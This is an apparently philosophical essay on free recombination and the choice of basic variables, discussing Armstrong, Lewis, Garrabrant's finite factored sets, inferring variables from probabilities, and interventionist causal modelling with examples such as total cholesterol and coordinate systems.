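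Two details of the theory are obstacles to treating its possible worlds as a product. First, Armstrong requires at least one tick in every row and every column, because he rejects properties that nothing has and particulars that have no properties. He calls this a minor but important qualification. In the sheet with four cells, only seven of the sixteen fillings meet the requirement, and because seven is prime, they can't form a product of smaller sets. In a sheet with ten rows and ten columns, the requirement excludes only about 2 per cent of the fillings, but the cells still do not combine freely. We could restore the missing fillings by reading a blank row as a world where the property doesn't exist and a blank column as a world where the particular doesn't.

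The second detail is whether two particulars swapping all their properties gives a new possibility. Lewis (1992), in his *Critical Notice* of Armstrong's 1989 book on possibility, explains that for Armstrong it doesn't, because he treats particulars as interchangeable hooks for properties. The sixteen fillings then represent only ten possibilities, and neither particular is still a factor. The number of particulars that have F isn't a factor either, since it divides the ten possibilities into unequal groups of three, four and three. The cells can be the factors only if it matters which particular has which properties.

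### Reasons to believe the dictum

The philosopher Jessica Wilson has asked why anyone should believe Hume's dictum. Hume argued that distinct ideas are separable, so we can conceive of one thing without the other, and that what we can conceive is possible. According to Wilson, modern defenders of the dictum neither accept his arguments nor offer their own. She considers whether the dictum could be true by definition or justified by intuition, and concludes that neither defence succeeds.

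What the dictum claims depends on what "distinct" means. If distinct things are those that can exist without each other, the dictum is true but useless for finding the parts of the world, because we must know what is possible before we can tell which things are distinct. If distinct things are those with no parts in common, the dictum is a substantive claim and needs support. *Recombination And Intrinsicality* finds a similar circle in the defence of Lewis's principle. Recombination relies on defining intrinsic properties as those a thing can have whatever accompanies it, but this definition relies on recombination.

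Caulton defends the dictum on practical grounds. Free variation gives philosophers of physics a wide and well-defined range of possibilities, which lets them say what a theory's laws rule out and compare what exists according to each of two theories. He presents the dictum as a thesis about reality, but a non-realist could accept these benefits and conclude only that it is useful to describe the world with variables that combine freely.

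### Necessary laws

Wilson notes in *From constitutional necessities to causal necessities* (2010) that both sides of the debate over free combination accept necessary connections between things that are only partly distinct, such as a set and its members. They disagree about wholly distinct things, especially causes and effects. Some philosophers hold that repelling other negative charges is part of what it is to be negatively charged, and therefore that a world with the same charges but different laws is impossible. Caulton separates what is possible given the laws from what is possible given only the things that exist, and claims free combination only for the second. Someone who thinks the laws are necessary would deny that the second range is wider than the first.

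Even if the laws are necessary, the world may still be a product, though of fewer variables. For example, if a law requires each of ten lamps to switch from on to off or off to on every second, a record of the lamps at three successive seconds has thirty entries and over a billion conceivable combinations. The law permits only 1,024 of them because the first ten entries determine the rest. The possible histories are still a product of ten variables, one for each lamp.

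Laws that restrict what can occur at a single moment are a greater threat to free combination. In his *Critical Notice*, Lewis considers a law that no particle has both positive and negative charge, which again allows only three of four combinations. He thinks Armstrong must be able to treat this law as contingent. Otherwise Armstrong would have to explain the exclusion by hidden structure in charge, which Lewis thinks only physicists should be the ones to discover. But on Armstrong's earlier account of laws, an exclusion law depends on some absolutely necessary exclusion, so his theory seems to require a necessary connection of the kind it forbids.

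### Parts that overlap

Suppose a strip has three squares, each black or white, giving it eight states. If we take the left two squares as one part and the right two as another, each part has four patterns, which makes sixteen combinations. Only eight can occur, because the parts share the middle square. If we take only the left and right squares as parts, they combine freely but don't determine the color of the middle square. To be factors, the parts must cover the whole strip without overlapping.

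Armstrong allows recombination only of particulars that share no parts and of universals, his term for properties and relations, that share no constituents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds* illustrates this restriction with water and hydronium, which share the constituents hydrogen and oxygen.

Elements without parts can't overlap, but such elements may not exist. Lewis describes how hydrogen atoms turned out to consist of electrons and protons, and protons of quarks, and raises the possibility that such division never ends. We may hope that necessary connections disappear at the simplest elements, but if there are none, we may never reach a level where everything combines freely. For such a world, Armstrong asks for a complete division into non-overlapping parts that stays free of necessary connections however far we analyse the parts' properties.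 He doesn't show that a world of endless structure would satisfy this condition.

### Which parts are basic

Even if the basic parts of reality combine freely, we don't know what they are, and Lewis shows how much depends on the answer. If the elements are whole particles, we can rearrange them but can't get new kinds of particle. If each particle is instead a "layer-cake" of a mass and a charge, we can combine the mass of an electron with the charge of a quark. For a single particle, the first view allows two possibilities (electron or quark) and the second allows four. So the rule that anything can combine with anything produces different state spaces for different choices of elements, and it doesn't determine which choice is right.

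Free combination also doesn't determine the variables when the state space is already fixed. Colour and mark combine freely, but so do colour and match. Similarly, we can replace q in a list of independent elementary propositions with "p and q are both true or both false", and the new list is still independent and describes every world completely. With three elementary propositions there are eight worlds, and all 840 ways of factoring them into three yes-or-no variables fit Wittgenstein's 2ⁿ rule equally well.

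Elementary propositions also have to be simple, but Wittgenstein did not say which propositions are elementary. In 1929 he dismissed attempts to work out their form in advance as "mere playing with words". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* finds a similar thought in the *Tractatus* and suggests that Wittgenstein may have had no settled view about what kinds of things the simplest names refer to.

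A realist can reply that the match is only a comparison between colour and mark, and so is not distinct from them in the sense that Hume's dictum requires. This reply is plausible for a painted object, but it assumes that colour and mark are the basic features, which free combination was supposed to establish. Lewis could appeal to his natural properties, but then naturalness would determine which variables are basic, and free combination would only describe how they behave.

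Borghini and Lando (2015) raise a further difficulty for Lewis. They think that something without parts might have had parts, and something with parts might have had none, but that his principle of recombination doesn't allow for this. If they are right, even the division of the world into parts may differ between states, and no single list of basic parts would suit every state.

Caulton also proposes working backwards from a range of possibilities to the parts whose free variation would produce it. One of his examples is multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that starts with scores for how dissimilar items are. The researcher places the items in a space so that the distances between them match the scores, using the fewest dimensions that give a good fit. She then treats these dimensions as the ways in which the items vary. The scores add structure that a bare set of possibilities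 lacks, as the neighbour relation did for the ring of four objects. But if she uses ordinary straight-line distance, she can rotate the axes without changing any distances, so the scores can determine how many variables to use but not which ones.

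## Finding variables from probabilities

Probabilities can sometimes determine which variables to use as well as how many. When some states are more likely than others, there may be only one factorization that fits the probabilities. People who count the same frequencies will then agree on that factorization, even if they describe the states in different words.

### Four states with unequal probabilities

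The objects have a colour C, a mark D and a match G between the two. If 30 per cent of objects are green, 20 per cent carry a 1, and colour and mark are independent, the probability of each state is the probability of its colour times the probability of its mark.

| State | Match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue object marked 0 | bleen | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Blue object marked 1 | grue | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
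| Green object marked 0 | grue | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Green object marked 1 | bleen | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |

A factorization fits a distribution if its factors are independent under that distribution. {C, D} fits this one because we built the distribution to make C and D independent. {C, G} does not fit. The probability that an object is bleen is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so if colour and match were independent, blue bleen objects would have probability 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.434, but the table has 0.56. {D, G} does not fit either, since independence would give 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496 for bleen objects marked 0, and the table again has 0.56.

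A quicker test works the same way for all three variables. Two of them are independent exactly when the third divides the four probabilities into two pairs with equal products. The match pairs 0.56 with 0.06 (bleen) and 0.14 with 0.24 (grue). Both products are 0.0336, so colour and mark are independent. The mark gives products of 0.1344 and 0.0084, and the colour gives 0.0784 and 0.0144, so neither of the other factorizations fits.

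This test uses only the states and their probabilities. A speaker who grew up with colour and match would find that her two variables are dependent, and that colour is independent of a third variable, which she considers artificial. The argument from relabelling no longer works. Swapping the two green states still turns {C, D} into {C, G}, but it also changes the distribution by putting 0.06 where 0.24 was.

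The trivial factorization also fits. It fits every distribution, because its single factor has no other factor to depend on. So {C, D} is the unique fit only among factorizations with two variables.

### Distributions that fit every factorization or none

If all four states have probability 0.25, the probabilities of any two states multiply to 0.0625, so all three two-variable factorizations fit. A uniform distribution therefore gives no more information about which factorization to choose than the set of states alone.

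Most distributions, however, fit no two-variable factorization. For example, if the states in the table have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the products are 0.04 and 0.06 for the match, 0.08 and 0.03 for the mark, and 0.12 and 0.02 for the colour. A two-variable factorization would need the products in one of these pairs to be equal.

Counting free numbers shows that this is the normal case. A distribution on four states has three free numbers, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. If {C, D} fits, it has only two, the frequency of green and the frequency of a 1. We can picture all the distributions as points in a solid, where those that fit a given factorization form a surface. The three surfaces have no volume, so a distribution chosen at random would almost certainly lie on none of them. The gap is wider for larger sets. A distribution on eight states has seven free numbers,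 but only three if it comes from three independent yes-or-no variables.

A fit is good evidence of some underlying structure, because it would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. But a researcher who looked only for factorizations of the states she observes would usually find just one variable. Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets gets further by allowing unobserved factors. Explaining it requires some definitions.

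### History, order and orthogonality

In a finite factored set, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. If the factors are C and D, the history of the colour is {C}, that of the mark is {D}, and that of the match is {C, D}. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the theory, Rohin Shah uses the numbers from 0 to 7 written as three binary digits, with each digit as a factor. The history of "is the number at least 2?" is the first two digits, because the answer is yes exactly when at least one of them is 1.

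There is always one smallest set of factors that determines a variable X, because the factors shared by any two determining sets also determine X. To see this, suppose that J and K are two sets of factors that each determine X, and take any two states, s and t, that agree on the factors J and K share. Because every combination of factor values is a state, there is a state u that has the values of s on J and the values of t on everything else. It agrees with s on all of J, so it has the same X-value as s. It also agrees with t on all of K, so it has the same X-value as t. Therefore s and t have the same X-value, which means the shared factors determine X. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version of this. The argument depends on the state space being a full product, because in a feasible set with gaps the state u might be missing.

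Garrabrant defines two relations from histories. X is before Y if every factor in the history of X is also in the history of Y, and strictly before it if Y's history also contains at least one other factor. X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. With C and D as factors, colour and mark are orthogonal, and both are strictly before the match. With C and G as factors, colour and match are orthogonal, and both are strictly before the mark. In general, X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

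The word "before" suggests causation, and a reader of Garrabrant's talk objected to this with an example. Ten envelopes contain numbers. In the first version, Alice looks into three of them and Bob looks into all ten. In the second, Alice tells Bob her three numbers and he opens the other seven envelopes. In the third, Bob opens all ten and tells Alice three of the numbers. In every version, what Alice learns depends on three envelopes and what Bob learns depends on all ten, so her knowledge is strictly before his, even in the third version, where she got it from him.

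The objection seems right, and "depends on fewer basic facts" would be a more accurate name for the relation. Garrabrant and his co-authors also make a more careful claim, which the story doesn't contradict. If the values of the factors become known one after another, in any order, the value of X becomes certain no later than the value of Y. This is disappointing for someone looking for causes, but it matters less to someone looking for basic variables, because "more basic" can reasonably mean depending on fewer basic facts.

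### The Game of Life

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a fixed rule determines a cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. MIRI's transcript uses it to illustrate histories. Suppose the first board is five cells by five. The cells on its edge lack some neighbours, so we can compute only the middle nine cells at the next step and only the central cell at the step after that. The rule is deterministic, so the first board determines the whole computation, and there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible computations. The 25 questions "was this cell alive at the start?", one for each cell, are a factorization of the set of these computations.

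Each of the nine cells at the second step has a history of nine starting cells. The central cell at the third step has all 25 starting cells in its history, so each of those nine cells is strictly before it. On a larger board, two cells are orthogonal if the squares of starting cells that feed into them don't overlap. Garrabrant compares a history to an event's past light cone, the region of spacetime that could have influenced the event.

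The last board couldn't replace the first as a source of factors, even if nothing were lost at the edges. An empty board and a board with one living cell both lead to an empty board, so the last board doesn't determine which computation took place. But some automata are reversible: every board comes from exactly one earlier board. If such an automaton runs on a board of fixed size, first and last boards match one to one. The cells of the last board then determine the whole computation and can have any combination of states, so they factor the set of computations as well as the cells of the first board do.

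Suppose a machine has two cells, which start with a colour C and a mark D. At each step the machine keeps the colour and replaces the mark with 0 if the two matched and 1 if they did not. This rule is reversible, since anyone who knows the colour and whether there was a match can work out the previous mark. The first board gives the factorization {C, D}, and the next gives {C, G}, where G is whether C and D matched. Relative to {C, D}, G comes after D, but relative to {C, G}, D comes after G. The computations are the same in both cases, so the rule alone doesn't determine which board comes first.

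Probabilities can favor one factorization over the other. If the starting cells are independent and have the frequencies in the table above, the cells of the next board are dependent, and only the first board's factorization fits. But someone could prepare the starting cells with exactly the dependence that makes the later cells independent, and then only the later board's factorization would fit. If all starting boards are equally likely, all later boards are too, because a reversible rule only rearranges them, and both factorizations fit. Treating the first board as basic therefore means assuming that independent sources of randomness feed into the beginning of the process.

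### Conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

Learning something can connect variables that were unconnected. Suppose someone tells us that an object is bleen, which leaves only the blue object marked 0 and the green object marked 1. The mark now determines the colour, so {D} is enough to determine the colour, as {C} already was. These two sets share no factors, and the empty set does not determine the colour. The earlier definition therefore no longer gives a unique smallest set.

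Garrabrant repairs this with a second condition. The history of X given an event E is the smallest set H of factors that meets both of these:

- Among the states in E, the values of the factors in H determine X.
- E contains every combination of the values it allows for the factors in H with the values it allows for the remaining factors.

The event "bleen" allows both colours and both marks, but it doesn't contain a blue object marked 1. The set {C} therefore fails the second condition, and the history of the colour given "bleen" is {C, D}. In the example with three binary digits, Rohin Shah imagines learning that all three are equal. The history of the first digit then grows to include all three digits. If we learn only that the first two are equal, the history includes just those two.

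X and Y are orthogonal given a third variable Z if, for every value z of Z, their histories given z have no factor in common. Colour and mark are orthogonal, but not given the match. They are also probabilistically independent, but not given the match, since you can tell a bleen object's mark from its colour.

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets makes this agreement exact. Consider all the distributions under which the factors are independent. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if every one of these distributions satisfies

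P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

for all values x, y and z. This equation is the usual condition for X and Y to be independent given Z. One direction is fairly easy, because variables computed from separate independent sources are themselves independent. The harder direction is that whenever the histories overlap, some distribution makes the variables dependent.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which X and Y are orthogonal given Z if they are independent given Z under one distribution and all sufficiently similar ones that fit the factorization. This holds because both sides of the equation for independence are polynomials in the probabilities of the factors' values, and two polynomials that agree throughout a small region agree everywhere. Variables that aren't orthogonal can still be independent under some distributions, but a small change in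 the probabilities can always make them dependent.

The theorem doesn't carry over to infinitely many factors. In MIRI's transcript, Garrabrant considers infinite strings of zeros and ones in which each digit is a factor, and asks whether a string is all zeros and whether it is all ones. For "all zeros" to have a positive probability, the probability that a digit is 0 must approach 1 along the string, and then "all ones" has probability zero. So under every distribution with independent digits, at least one of the two questions has an answer with probability 1, which makes the questions independent. Yet both depend on every digit, so they shouldn't count as orthogonal.

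Even histories can fail to exist. Whether an infinite string of digits contains finitely many ones doesn't depend on its first digit, or its first million, so any endless tail of the string is enough to settle it. No digit belongs to all of these tails, so there is no smallest sufficient set of digits, and therefore no history. Garrabrant expected in 2021 that the theorem would hold for a finite number of factors with infinitely many values each. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) restates the finite theory on measurable spaces, the standard mathematical setting for probability on infinite sets. It remarks that the finite case needs no reference measure, which suggests that the general one does. The infinite case matters to a realist because positions and temperatures seem to have infinitely many values, and there may be infinitely many places for something to be.

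### How colour comes out before match

The theorem starts from a factored set and derives facts about independence. To find variables we have to reason in the opposite direction, so Garrabrant turns statistics into a list of rules. Two variables must be orthogonal if they are independent in the data, and must not be orthogonal if they are dependent. He then asks which claims about order hold in every factored set that obeys the rules.

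For the coloured and marked objects, two rules are enough: colour and mark are orthogonal, and the mark is not orthogonal to itself. The second rule means that both marks occur, so the mark's history isn't empty. H(C), H(D) and H(G) denote the three histories.

1. The mark and the match together determine the colour, so every factor in H(C) is in H(D) or H(G).
2. H(C) and H(D) have no factor in common, so every factor in H(C) must be in H(G). Colour is therefore before match.
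3. Suppose that H(C) and H(G) were equal. The colour and the match together determine the mark, so every factor in H(D) would be in H(C).
4. But H(D) has no factor in common with H(C), so it would have to be empty, and the second rule excludes that. Colour is therefore strictly before match.

Repeating the same steps with colour and mark exchanged puts the mark strictly before the match. Given two yes-or-no variables, Pearl's method checks only whether they are independent and infers no direction in either case. Garrabrant can infer a direction because he also counts the match as a variable.

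He hopes that this will give a statistical meaning to the idea that blue is a better concept than bleen. It does in this example, but not in Goodman's original riddle, where nobody has data from after the future time t, so colour and match have always varied together.

### Coincidences

Inferring orthogonality from independence requires an assumption beyond the theorem, because the theorem is about all the distributions that fit a factored set, while the data come from only one. Garrabrant assumes that this distribution is in general position, meaning that all its independences come from the structure rather than from coincidences in the probabilities. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

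Most of the trouble comes from probabilities of one half. Let 30 per cent of objects be green as before, but let half of them carry a 1, still independently of colour. The probabilities become 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Both {C, D} and {C, G} fit, because a blue object is now as likely to be bleen as a green one is. If we add both independences to the list of rules, the colour shares no factor with the mark or the match, although those two together determine it. Its history would then have to be empty, which is impossible because colour varies, so no factored set satisfies the rules.

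A critic of the talk gave an example. Let X be whether someone is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. By definition, each has probability one half. Suppose 60 per cent of people are above both medians or below both. Then height is independent of whether the two answers match, since they match for 60 per cent of both tall and short people. By the reasoning above, height comes strictly before age. But age is independent of the match for the same reason, so age also comes strictly before height.

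Garrabrant can reply that such distributions are infinitely rare among all possible distributions. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two fair coins, where the first coin's result is independent of whether the two results match. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, that independence disappears. (The paper biases the first coin instead, but biasing only that coin would leave the independence intact.) The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their bias.

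This reply is mathematically sound, but people don't choose probabilities at random. Medians split populations in half by definition. The same paper mentions combining a message with random bits, as in encryption, where the result is independent of the message as long as the bits are perfectly fair. People make the bits fair because they want that independence. In practice, a near coincidence can be as bad as an exact one. With one fair coin and one 51 per cent coin, a researcher needs about ten thousand pairs of tosses before the dependence is twice as large as its standard error.

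In Filan's interview, Garrabrant concedes much of this and even suggests that his framework does not allow rational probabilities. That seems too strong, since 0.3 and 0.2 are rational and cause no coincidence among the four states. He proposes to fix the problem by adding symmetries to the factored set. For strings of five bits, for example, a symmetry could allow any two positions to be swapped. The model would then cover only distributions in which the bits are independent and all have the same bias, so equal probabilities would result from the structure rather than from coincidence. He had not worked out how inference would work with such models, and he did not expect the fundamental theorem to hold for them unchanged.

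### Hidden factors

Most distributions fit only the trivial factorization, so Garrabrant infers facts about models instead of inferring a factorization of the observed states. A model is a finite factored set with a function that maps each of its members to an observed state. Several members may map to the same observed state, so the model can contain unobserved differences. Some observed states may have no member mapped to them, so a researcher can start with all combinations of her variables without assuming that each one can occur.

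Rohin Shah gives the example of rain and a wet pavement. Rain makes the pavement wet, so the two variables are dependent and can't both be factors. A model can instead have three factors:

- Did it rain?
- If it rained, did the pavement get wet?
- If it didn't rain, did the pavement get wet?

These three questions can all be independent, and their eight combinations of answers map to four observed states. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and the pavement gets wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of the others. Then 27 per cent of days are rainy with a wet pavement, 3 per cent rainy with a dry one, 14 per cent rainless with a wet one and 56 per cent rainless with a dry one. No two-variable factorization of the four states fits these probabilities, but the three-factor model does. In that model, the history of rain contains one factor and the history of wetness contains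 all three, so rain is strictly before wetness.

The frequencies also fit a model in which wetness is strictly before rain. The pavement is wet on 41 per cent of days, and it rained on about 66 per cent of the wet days and 5 per cent of the dry ones. Three factors built from these numbers give exactly the same four frequencies. Garrabrant therefore counts an order as inferred only if it holds in every model that satisfies the rules. "Colour before match" meets this condition, but inferring "rain before wetness" requires other evidence.

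Larger cases work the same way. Daniel Filan asked about three yes-or-no variables in a chain, where R influences S and S influences T. According to MIRI's transcript, the model has one factor for the value of R, one for how S responds to R, and one for how T responds to S. One yes-or-no variable can respond to another in four ways, so the model has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 members for eight observed states.

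A realist may not like this result. One of the basic variables in the model is whether the pavement would have been wet without rain, which nobody can observe on a rainy day. The factors are also far from unique, since we can always add another coin to a model and ignore how it lands. Even colour need not be a factor. An object might be green only when it has received both yellow and blue dye, so that two hidden factors determine its colour. Colour is more basic than match in every model of the coloured and marked objects, but the basic variables differ between models.

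There are infinitely many models of any set of observations, so nobody can check them all. As of his 2021 talk, Garrabrant had not proved that a computer could always decide whether a given order follows from a list of rules. He suspected it could, because there is probably a limit to how large a model one has to consider.

### Factored space models

Garrabrant and colleagues reformulated the theory in 2024 in terms closer to ordinary statistics. Let P be a distribution on a finite set of possible observations. A factored space model of P is a product of finitely many finite sets, together with a function from that product to the observations. Some distribution on the product must make the factors independent and give each observation the probability it has under P. Garrabrant and colleagues rename orthogonality "structural independence". Their main theorem restates the fundamental theorem,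 with a simpler proof.

The paper also compares these models with Pearl's causal graphs. Any causal graph can be turned into a factored space model with one factor for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes, as in the example of the rain. The variables then keep all the independences that the graph implies, and one variable is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when it comes strictly before the other in the model.

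The reverse translation sometimes fails because causal graphs are poorly suited to variables that are functions of other variables. Let X be a list of the energies of all the particles in a gas, let Y be their average, and let Z be Y plus some random noise, like the reading of an imperfect thermometer. Given Y, X provides no further information about Z, and given X, neither does Y. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, but the thermometer's reading does depend on the gas, so no causal graph matches the independences among the three variables. A factored space model can represent them, so a modeller can include both the particles and the temperature without first deciding which level of description is the real one.

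Every distribution has a factored space model, because we can always use a single factor whose values are the observations themselves. In this trivial model, all non-constant variables have the same history, so none is strictly before another and no two are structurally independent. The existence of a factored space model is therefore no evidence that the world is a product of several variables.

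Under the trivial model, the independence of colour and mark is an accident. The model can reproduce the four probabilities in the table, but it could also have produced 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model with colour and mark as factors could not, so it explains something that the trivial model leaves unexplained. That is a good reason to prefer it, of the kind scientists give for preferring one theory to another, but the preference doesn't follow from the theorem. The same reason doesn't support a model with more factors when the distribution has no independences to explain, as with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

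Garrabrant thinks probabilities might still reveal hidden factors in such cases. Suppose three yes-or-no factors produce five possible observations. A distribution on five observations normally has four free numbers, but three factors can supply only three, one for each factor. The distributions they can produce therefore lie on a surface within the four-dimensional space of all distributions. Finding the data on that surface would be evidence for the three factors, even if no two observed variables were independent. In the 2021 talk, this was an idea for later research, without a worked method.

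### Whose probabilities

In an interview, Filan asked Garrabrant how he could find the factored structure of his own life, which he can't rerun many times. Garrabrant answered that the method, like Pearl's, makes the most sense for a trial that one can repeat a huge number of times. Making coloured and marked objects in a factory is such a trial, but the history of the universe isn't. If a state is a complete description of the world, only one state is ever actual, so the frequencies needed to test factorizations of the state space don't exist.

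Garrabrant also allows the probabilities to be someone's degrees of belief, which don't require repetition. But then the variables can differ between people who each reason well from what they know. Suppose that a second box contains objects of which 80 per cent are green and, independently, 70 per cent carry a 1, and that a fair coin decides which box an object comes from. Someone who knows that it came from the first box has the probabilities in the table, and {C, D} fits them. Someone who knows what both boxes contain, but not how the coin landed, averages the two boxes and gets 0.31, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.31. None of the two-variable factorizations fits these probabilities. A third person, who knows nothing about the boxes, gives each state a probability of a quarter, and all of the two-variable factorizations fit.

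A realist can reply that the second person will do better once she includes the box in her description, because colour and mark are independent within each box. That is fair, but it relies on how the objects came about rather than on anyone's degrees of belief. Physical chances, if they exist, would serve the realist's purpose because they don't depend on what anybody knows. The realist would still have to show that the chances of whole world-states have the right independences, and a typical distribution has none.

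Even objective probabilities may not give her a single answer for all objects of a kind. In another factory, 30 per cent of objects are green, and a machine tries to print the matching mark on each object but fails 20 per cent of the time, whatever the colour. The four states, in the order of the table, now have probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. These are the first factory's probabilities with the last two exchanged, and {C, G} fits them, but {C, D} does not. Here the match is a natural variable because it records whether the machine worked, and the mark is the derived variable.

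So probabilities support a limited realism. In either factory, anyone who collects enough data will find the same variables to be more basic, whatever vocabulary she starts from. A non-realist who thinks the choice of variables depends on the modeller's purposes has no good explanation of that. But she is learning about the process that makes the objects. The two factories produce the same four states with different basic variables, so the variables don't belong to the states themselves.

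## Finding variables by intervention and by training neural networks

An observer has to count many objects to learn which variables a factory treats separately, but someone who can act on an object may need only one. If she repaints it and its mark stays the same, she has changed the colour separately. This suggests choosing variables that people can change one at a time.

### Changing one variable at a time

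The rule fits interventionism, the theory that one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. The philosopher James Woodward, the theory's best-known defender, notes in *The problem of variable choice* that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about the causes in the same system. He assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them.

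One criterion for choosing variables is that interventions on them should be well defined. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists Woodward among the philosophers and statisticians who want this because an ambiguous intervention can give misleading information about its effects. In related work, Woodward asks for "independent fixability", which means that it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. This must be possible given logic, mathematics and relations such as that of part to whole, whether or not anyone has the tools to do it.

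Independent fixability is close to logical independence, so it rules out listing colour, mark and match together but allows any two of them. Choosing between the pairs depends on what the available tools do. Suppose a workshop has one tool that repaints an object, one that restamps it, and one that does both at once.

| Tools | Variables they change one at a time |
|---|---|
| Repaint, restamp | colour and mark |
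| Do both, restamp | colour and match |
| Do both, repaint | mark and match |

With the second pair of tools, doing both changes the colour but not the match, and restamping changes the match but not the colour. A worker who had only those tools would see the mark as the variable she can't change without changing something else.

Frederick Eberhardt's *Green and grue causal variables* studies the same problem for quantities. It builds on Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. Eberhardt extends this result to linear models in general. He then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help choose between the sets.

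A heated room shows why neither gives an easy answer. Suppose each step on the heater's dial adds two degrees to the temperature, so that T = 2H + R, where T is the temperature, H is the dial setting and R is the temperature the room would have with the heater off. If we describe the room by H and T, the heater causes the temperature. If we describe it by H and R, neither variable affects the other. Turning the dial changes both variables in the first description but only H in the second. Opening a window changes only one variable in each description, T in the first and R in the second. The second description gives the simpler causal system, but someone who wants to know how to warm the room needs the first.

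### Total cholesterol

Medical researchers have run into the problem of ambiguous interventions. They long thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and they tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered it. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite.

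Total cholesterol includes both low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which raises the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which lowers it. Suppose a patient has an LDL level of 120 and an HDL level of 60, for a total of 180. A doctor could raise the total to 200 by raising LDL to 140 or HDL to 80. These two interventions have opposite effects on the patient's risk, so the effect of raising the total by 20 depends on which one the doctor chooses. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used this example in 2004 to introduce the idea of an ambiguous manipulation.

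*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity would remain even without random error or hidden common causes, so a larger or more careful trial wouldn't remove it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a version with only two variables, the total and heart disease, and argues that no causal graph gives the right results for the interventions it examines. An arrow in either direction fails, and leaving out the arrow fails because the two variables are correlated.

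The three variables also don't form a product. Let LDL be 100, 120 or 140 and HDL be 40, 60 or 80, in any combination. This gives nine states and five possible totals, from 140 to 220. Of the 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 combinations of LDL, HDL and total, only nine can occur, because LDL and HDL determine the total. Dropping any one of colour, mark and match leaves a product, whereas dropping HDL here doesn't, since a patient with an LDL of 140 can't have a total of 140. The five totals divide the nine states into groups of one, two, three, two and one, so by the equal-size rule the total isn't a factor in any factorization of these states.

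We can sometimes treat a sum as a cause. If LDL and HDL had the same effect on the arteries, it wouldn't matter how a doctor raised total cholesterol. The temperature of a gas is this kind of variable when we want to predict a thermometer's reading. So whether an intervention is well defined depends on which effects we want to predict.

### Causal models with constraints

Doctors often need total cholesterol on the same list as its parts, because LDL is hard to measure directly and they estimate it from the total and other measurements. Standard causal models don't allow this, because they let a modeller set all the variables at once to any combination of values, so the possible settings form a full product. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends these models to variables with non-causal ties. Its examples include parts and wholes, pounds and kilograms,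 and molecular and large-scale descriptions of a gas.

A standard causal model consists of variables and equations for how some of them depend on others. Beckers and colleagues add a feasible set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraints between variables. When a modeller intervenes on a variable, she looks for states that satisfy both the remaining equations and the constraints.

This is not enough by itself, as their temperature example shows. A patient's temperature is 35°C (95°F), and heatstroke begins at 40°C. An equation determines the Celsius value from outside conditions, and a conversion gives the Fahrenheit value. If we set the Fahrenheit value to 104, the equation still keeps the Celsius value at 35, so no state satisfies both the equation and the conversion. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. Once we disconnect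 the Celsius value, the conversion raises it to 40 and the model correctly predicts heatstroke.

If we set total cholesterol and disconnect only LDL, HDL keeps its value and LDL makes up the difference. If we disconnect only HDL, the reverse happens. If we disconnect both, the model represents the ambiguity of the intervention by having many solutions, one for each way of dividing the new total between LDL and HDL.

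Another of their examples matters more for the choice of variables. A point lies in a plane, and we can give its position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, X and Y, or by its distance from the origin, R, and its angle. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), so that R is 5, and someone asks us to set X to 4. There are three natural ways to do it:

- Keep Y fixed and slide the point sideways to (4, 4).
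- Keep the angle fixed and slide it outwards to about (4, 5.3).
- Keep the distance fixed and rotate it to (4, 3).

Setting X to 6 would be impossible in the third way, because no point at distance 5 has an X of 6.

So the instruction "change X and nothing else" is incomplete until someone specifies the other variables. Both coordinate systems meet the rule that their variables can be changed one at a time, since we can change X while holding Y fixed, or the distance while holding the angle fixed. The rule therefore doesn't determine which coordinate system to use. The framework of Beckers and colleagues allows a modeller to keep both and specifies exactly how they are related.

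### The world or the agent's tools

Suppose two cranes move containers around the same yard. The first runs on rails, and its controls move a container north–south or east–west, so its operator can change X and Y one at a time. The second has a rotating arm, and its controls swing the arm or move the container along it, so its operator can change angle and distance one at a time. The containers have the same possible positions in both cases, so which variables can be changed separately seems to depend on the crane in this example.

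A realist can point out that some lists of variables fail whatever tools anyone has. No drug could raise total cholesterol while leaving the level of every part unchanged, and no machine could change only the match between colour and mark. Interventions can therefore rule out some lists on objective grounds. Counting every physically possible intervention, including those that a given agent can't perform, would help the realist less, because both cranes would then count, and so would both lists. When several lists remain, an agent's actions can favour one of them, which is an objective fact about the agent and the world together.

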